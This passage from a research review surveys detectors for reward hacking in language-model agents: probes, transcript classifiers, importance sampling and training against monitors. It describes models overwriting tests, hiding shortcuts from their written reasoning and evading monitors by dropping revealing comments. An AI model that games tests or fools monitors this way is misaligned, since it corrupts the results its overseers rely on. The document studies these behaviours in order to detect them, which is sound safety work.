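The file features include signs that the code contains the visible test inputs or outputs. These features alone did about as well as the activations, and combining the two did better than either. But the activations are available sooner, and they already gave an AUC of 0.949 three-quarters of the way through the agent's final turn.

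The combined detector caught 99% of hacks while flagging 1% of honest runs. In the earlier example of 100 hacks among 8,000 passes, it would flag 99 hacks and 79 honest fixes, so about 56% of its flags would be correct. The circuit-based test would do about as well if unusual solutions made up 1% of the honest fixes. Because that test takes far more resources, it would be worth using only if it caught hacks for which nobody has labels.

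Jiang and colleagues also found that detectors trained only on successful hacks can miss failed attempts. On tasks with editable tests, these detectors recognized successful exploits, but their AUCs for all attempted shortcuts ranged from 0.13 to 0.65. Many did worse than guessing because they had learned to classify failed attempts as honest. A per-input test that measures reward can also miss failed attempts. If the coding agent special-cases two of three tests and fails the third, it earns nothing, so scrubbing has no reward to remove. Measuring the probability of the key action would avoid this problem.

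In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter network on a laptop to detect reward hacking from transcripts alone. The transcripts came from Terminal-Wrench, a benchmark of command-line tasks in which researchers had prompted agents to hack. On 442 runs, the network had an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.951 for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the network cost roughly a ten-thousandth as much as the judge. On the full set of 690 runs, the network's AUC was 0.947. The full set includes agents that received the prompt but did not hack, which are harder to tell from real hackers.

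At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the network detected 91% of the hacks in those 442 runs, and the judge detected 71%. In the coding example, the network would flag 91 hacks and 395 honest fixes, so fewer than one in five flags would be correct.

The network also relied heavily on what the agents wrote about their plans. When the researchers removed that text and left only the commands and their output, the AUC fell to 0.62. A new network trained on the reduced transcripts reached 0.76. In another test, the researchers had a language model rewrite the reasoning in neutral terms while leaving every command unchanged. The network then missed 7 of 30 hacks it had previously detected.

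A model that hacks without mentioning it is harder to catch by reading its reasoning. *Is it thinking or cheating?* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes the answer from a problem's ID number but writes out reasoning that never refers to it. The paper's detector, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short, forces the model to answer and checks how much reward the answer earns. When interrupted early, a model that has already found the answer should earn more reward than one that still has to work it out. TRACE detected these hacks better than a monitor that read the reasoning. Like causal scrubbing, it disturbs the process and measures the reward, but it doesn't examine the model's internals.

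Some hacks are hard to see in any single response. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B using a language model judge with a planted bias, such as a preference for self-praising answers. They tracked the score with and without the bias, so they knew roughly when the model began to exploit it. An agent that read only the training logs then tried to identify when the exploitation began.

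The agent detected hacking in all six runs where it occurred, and its estimates of when it began were off by a combined 120 training steps. In one run, the hacking began around step 478 and the agent estimated step 482. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six runs. The agent did better because it could compare early answers with later ones. Such comparisons could also help detect padding, which the per-input test tends to miss.

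### Estimating hacks too rare to sample

All of these detectors need a hack to occur before they can flag it, and a very rare hack may not appear in any reasonable sample. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate the rate of such hacks by importance sampling. The method makes the hack more common by giving the model an opening passage of reasoning that encourages it. It then corrects for how unlikely the model was to write that passage itself:

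estimated rate = average of (1 if the run is a hack, otherwise 0) × p / q

p is the probability that the model under study would write the passage, and q is the probability that the passage's source would write it. If the source writes it one time in ten and the model would write it one time in a million, each hack that results counts as 0.00001 of a hack.

The passages came from a copy of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned on exploits that included no reasoning. They hoped the copy's reasoning would lead to exploits but still read like the original model's. They tested the method on GPT-OSS-20B while fine-tuning it on programming exploits. At the first checkpoint, the model hacked in about 0.03% of attempts, but the method's estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The estimates became much more accurate once hacking was common, but by then they were no longer needed.

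The trend in the estimates was more useful. From the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated six cases where a type of exploit later became common from ten where it did not. EleutherAI cautions that this was an easy test, since most of the ten came from models that had never trained on exploits.

The method underestimated early hacks because it was based on the assumption that a model reasons about cheating before it cheats. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of the successful exploits followed reasoning with no word such as "exploit" or "bypass" and looked accidental. By a later checkpoint, that share had fallen to 16.7%. If the same happens in the coding agent, its first hacks may come from the ordinary computation it uses to write code. A hypothesis about honest fixes might then explain those hacks too, and the per-input test would show no gap until a more specialized mechanism formed.

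### Training a model against a detector

Developers may also use a detector during training so that hacks stop earning rewards, but training then rewards hacks that evade the detector. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) tested this in *Steering RL Training*, using Qwen3-4B on programming problems. The model could hack by defining its own version of the function that tested its code. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. After 200 training steps without any safeguard, it hacked in 79% of responses, and in another 14% it gave a correct answer but still overwrote the tests.

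The researchers tried several monitors, including a linear probe that read activations and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. They either deducted reward from flagged responses or left those responses out of training. When they deducted reward, the probe prevented hacking in all three runs, even though it classified only 80% of responses correctly. Hacking still took over in one of three runs with a monitor whose labels were artificially noisy and correct 90% of the time. The probe's mistakes may be less harmful than random ones, perhaps because it also penalizes behavior that leads up to hacking. But with so few runs, the difference could easily be luck.

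Leaving out flagged responses worked less well. Hacking took over in one run with the probe and two with the judge. In the runs where hacking took over, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one run where the judge failed to stop hacking, the responses had grown much longer, and the judge was worse at reading long responses. In another where the probe failed, comments that misdescribed the code became more common. Wong and colleagues treat both as possible examples of evasion.

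Jiang and colleagues found clearer evidence when they deducted reward for hacks detected by a monitor based on word frequencies. The model stopped writing the comments that revealed its shortcuts. The monitor's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, and the share of passing training runs that cheated returned to 46%. An activation monitor not used during that training still flagged 96% of those shortcuts.

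Basing the deductions on activation monitors worked much better. With large enough deductions, cheating fell from 82–91% of passes to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. However, when the deduction was only half the reward for passing, a detected hack still earned more reward than an honest failure, and one version of the monitor left cheating at 81%. Detectors that used simple features of the code also resisted evasion for 240 steps. The results favor detectors that read something the model can't easily change without giving up the hack, which could be its activations or the code itself.

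These runs used small models and lasted a few hundred steps, and longer training might produce models that evade the activation monitors too. A detector based on a circuit's residual would be subject to the same training pressure. If developers deducted reward for large per-input gaps, training would favor hacks that use the same components as honest work.

### Whether artificial hacks resemble natural ones

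The studies produced their hacks in very different ways:

| Study | How the hacks arose | What the detector reads |
|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm and colleagues | Fine-tuning on examples of hacks | Autoencoder features |
| Beigi and colleagues | Training on human preferences or a proxy for them | Features of a separate reward network |
| Wu and Tang | Reinforcement learning, no prompt to hack | Whole activations |
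| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Reinforcement learning, with the exploits described and forbidden | Compressed activations |
| Wong and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, no prompt to hack | Whole activations or text |
| Jiang and colleagues | Prompts that permit shortcuts | Whole activations and files |
| Belenky and colleagues | Prompts that ask for hacks | Transcripts |
| EleutherAI | Fine-tuning on examples of hacks | Sampled behavior |

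When a prompt tells a model to cheat, a detector might learn to recognize the instruction instead of the cheating. Jiang and colleagues found that their detectors still worked on runs without the permissive wording, with AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00. The detectors were less reliable on new kinds of hack. Those trained without examples of test tampering detected it with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.82. In a different programming environment, one version of the activation monitor scored 0.917, but the version that had done best in the original environment scored 0.634.

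Some researchers insert hacks into finished transcripts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a benchmark of 169 long runs by research agents, of which 41 contain natural hacks and 128 contain inserted ones. The agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, and their hacks were of only a few types. The typical run has 264 commands, one of which is a hack. Inserted hacks are useful for testing whether a monitor can find that command, but less useful for studying internal causes, because the agent did not generate the command. The agent's activations on the edited transcript would show how it processes a hack, which may differ from what makes it commit one.

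Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor learned from synthetic text and then detected hacks that arose in reinforcement learning, but the synthetic text described the same exploits that the model later used. PulseAugur's *Study finds synthetic reward hacking data doesn't reflect real-world AI behavior*, a machine-written research summary, describes the opposite result for code-generating models, in which monitors trained on synthetic hacks did poorly on hacks that arose in training. The two results are compatible if synthetic data works only for exploits that researchers anticipate.

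Hacks learned from fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning are also hard to tell apart in practice. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can learn to hack from fine-tuning data in which only 1% of the examples are hacks. The behavior then returns during reinforcement learning, which strengthens it and spreads it to other kinds of task. A hack that seems to come from reinforcement learning alone may therefore have started with a few examples in the fine-tuning data.

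The main difference for circuit analysis may be how the hacking mechanism develops. Fine-tuning on hacks shows the model finished examples from the start, while the models in Wu and Tang's experiments had to find a hack that worked. They first rewrote the tests with checks that their own code failed, then went back to honest attempts, and after about 25 steps began rewriting the tests again, this time so that they checked nothing. On easier problems, where honest attempts earned more reward, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking. A mechanism that forms this way could share far more with the model's honest problem-solving than one installed by fine-tuning, but none of these studies traced the circuits to check.

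### The missing experiment

Studies of mechanistic anomaly detection come closest to testing the per-input idea. Johnston and colleagues tried a wide range of internal features and scoring rules on "quirky" models, which are deliberately trained to behave abnormally in some situations. Some detectors separated normal from abnormal cases well on particular tasks. The researchers concluded that the methods might be good enough for low-stakes uses, but high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and ways to evaluate them.

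None of the detectors described here scrubs a model according to a circuit hypothesis and uses the size of the gap to flag reward hacks. This looks feasible on a small scale. Wong and colleagues' environment is a good place to start because it is public, the model learns to hack without being prompted to, and the full set of tests shows which answers are correct. The model also writes a single response, so the analyst doesn't have to scrub a long run of commands.

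Researchers would save the model at about 80 to 100 training steps, when it discovers the hack. By the end of training, about 93% of responses try to overwrite the tests, which leaves too few honest ones for a trusted set. The model chooses whether to hack after it has written its solution, when it either stops or starts to define a test function. Researchers would find a circuit hypothesis that explains this choice on trusted responses, where the model stops. They would then scrub new responses at the same point, using replacements from the trusted set, and measure how much the probability of the model's actual choice falls.

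For comparison, they would train one probe on autoencoder features, one on the error term and one on whole activations. They would also need to scrub the model with random circuits of the same size. A rare choice may be easier to disrupt than a common one, so a gap on hacks would mean little if random circuits produced it too. The possible results would point to different explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
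|---|---|
| The features reveal the hacks as well as whole activations do | The hack is not confined to the autoencoder's error |
| The error term reveals hacks that the features miss | The autoencoder has no features for something specific to those hacks |
| The gap is large on hacks, and the features involved are familiar | The hypothesis is missing a connection between familiar features |
| The gap is no larger on hacks than on honest responses | The hypothesis already covers the hack, or the replacements preserve it |

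The second result would support the original worry most directly.

Overwriting a test function is easy to see in the code, so a circuit-based detector that caught it would add little to the 22 file features. The more important test would use hacks that leave few signs in the text. Possible subjects are the open Olmo models described in *Some Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, which learned to hack in reinforcement learning. When a stronger penalty kept one model closer to its original behavior, its written reasoning more often failed to reflect what it was doing. If the per-input gap revealed those hacks when the text monitors and probes did not, circuit analysis would be worth the extra work.
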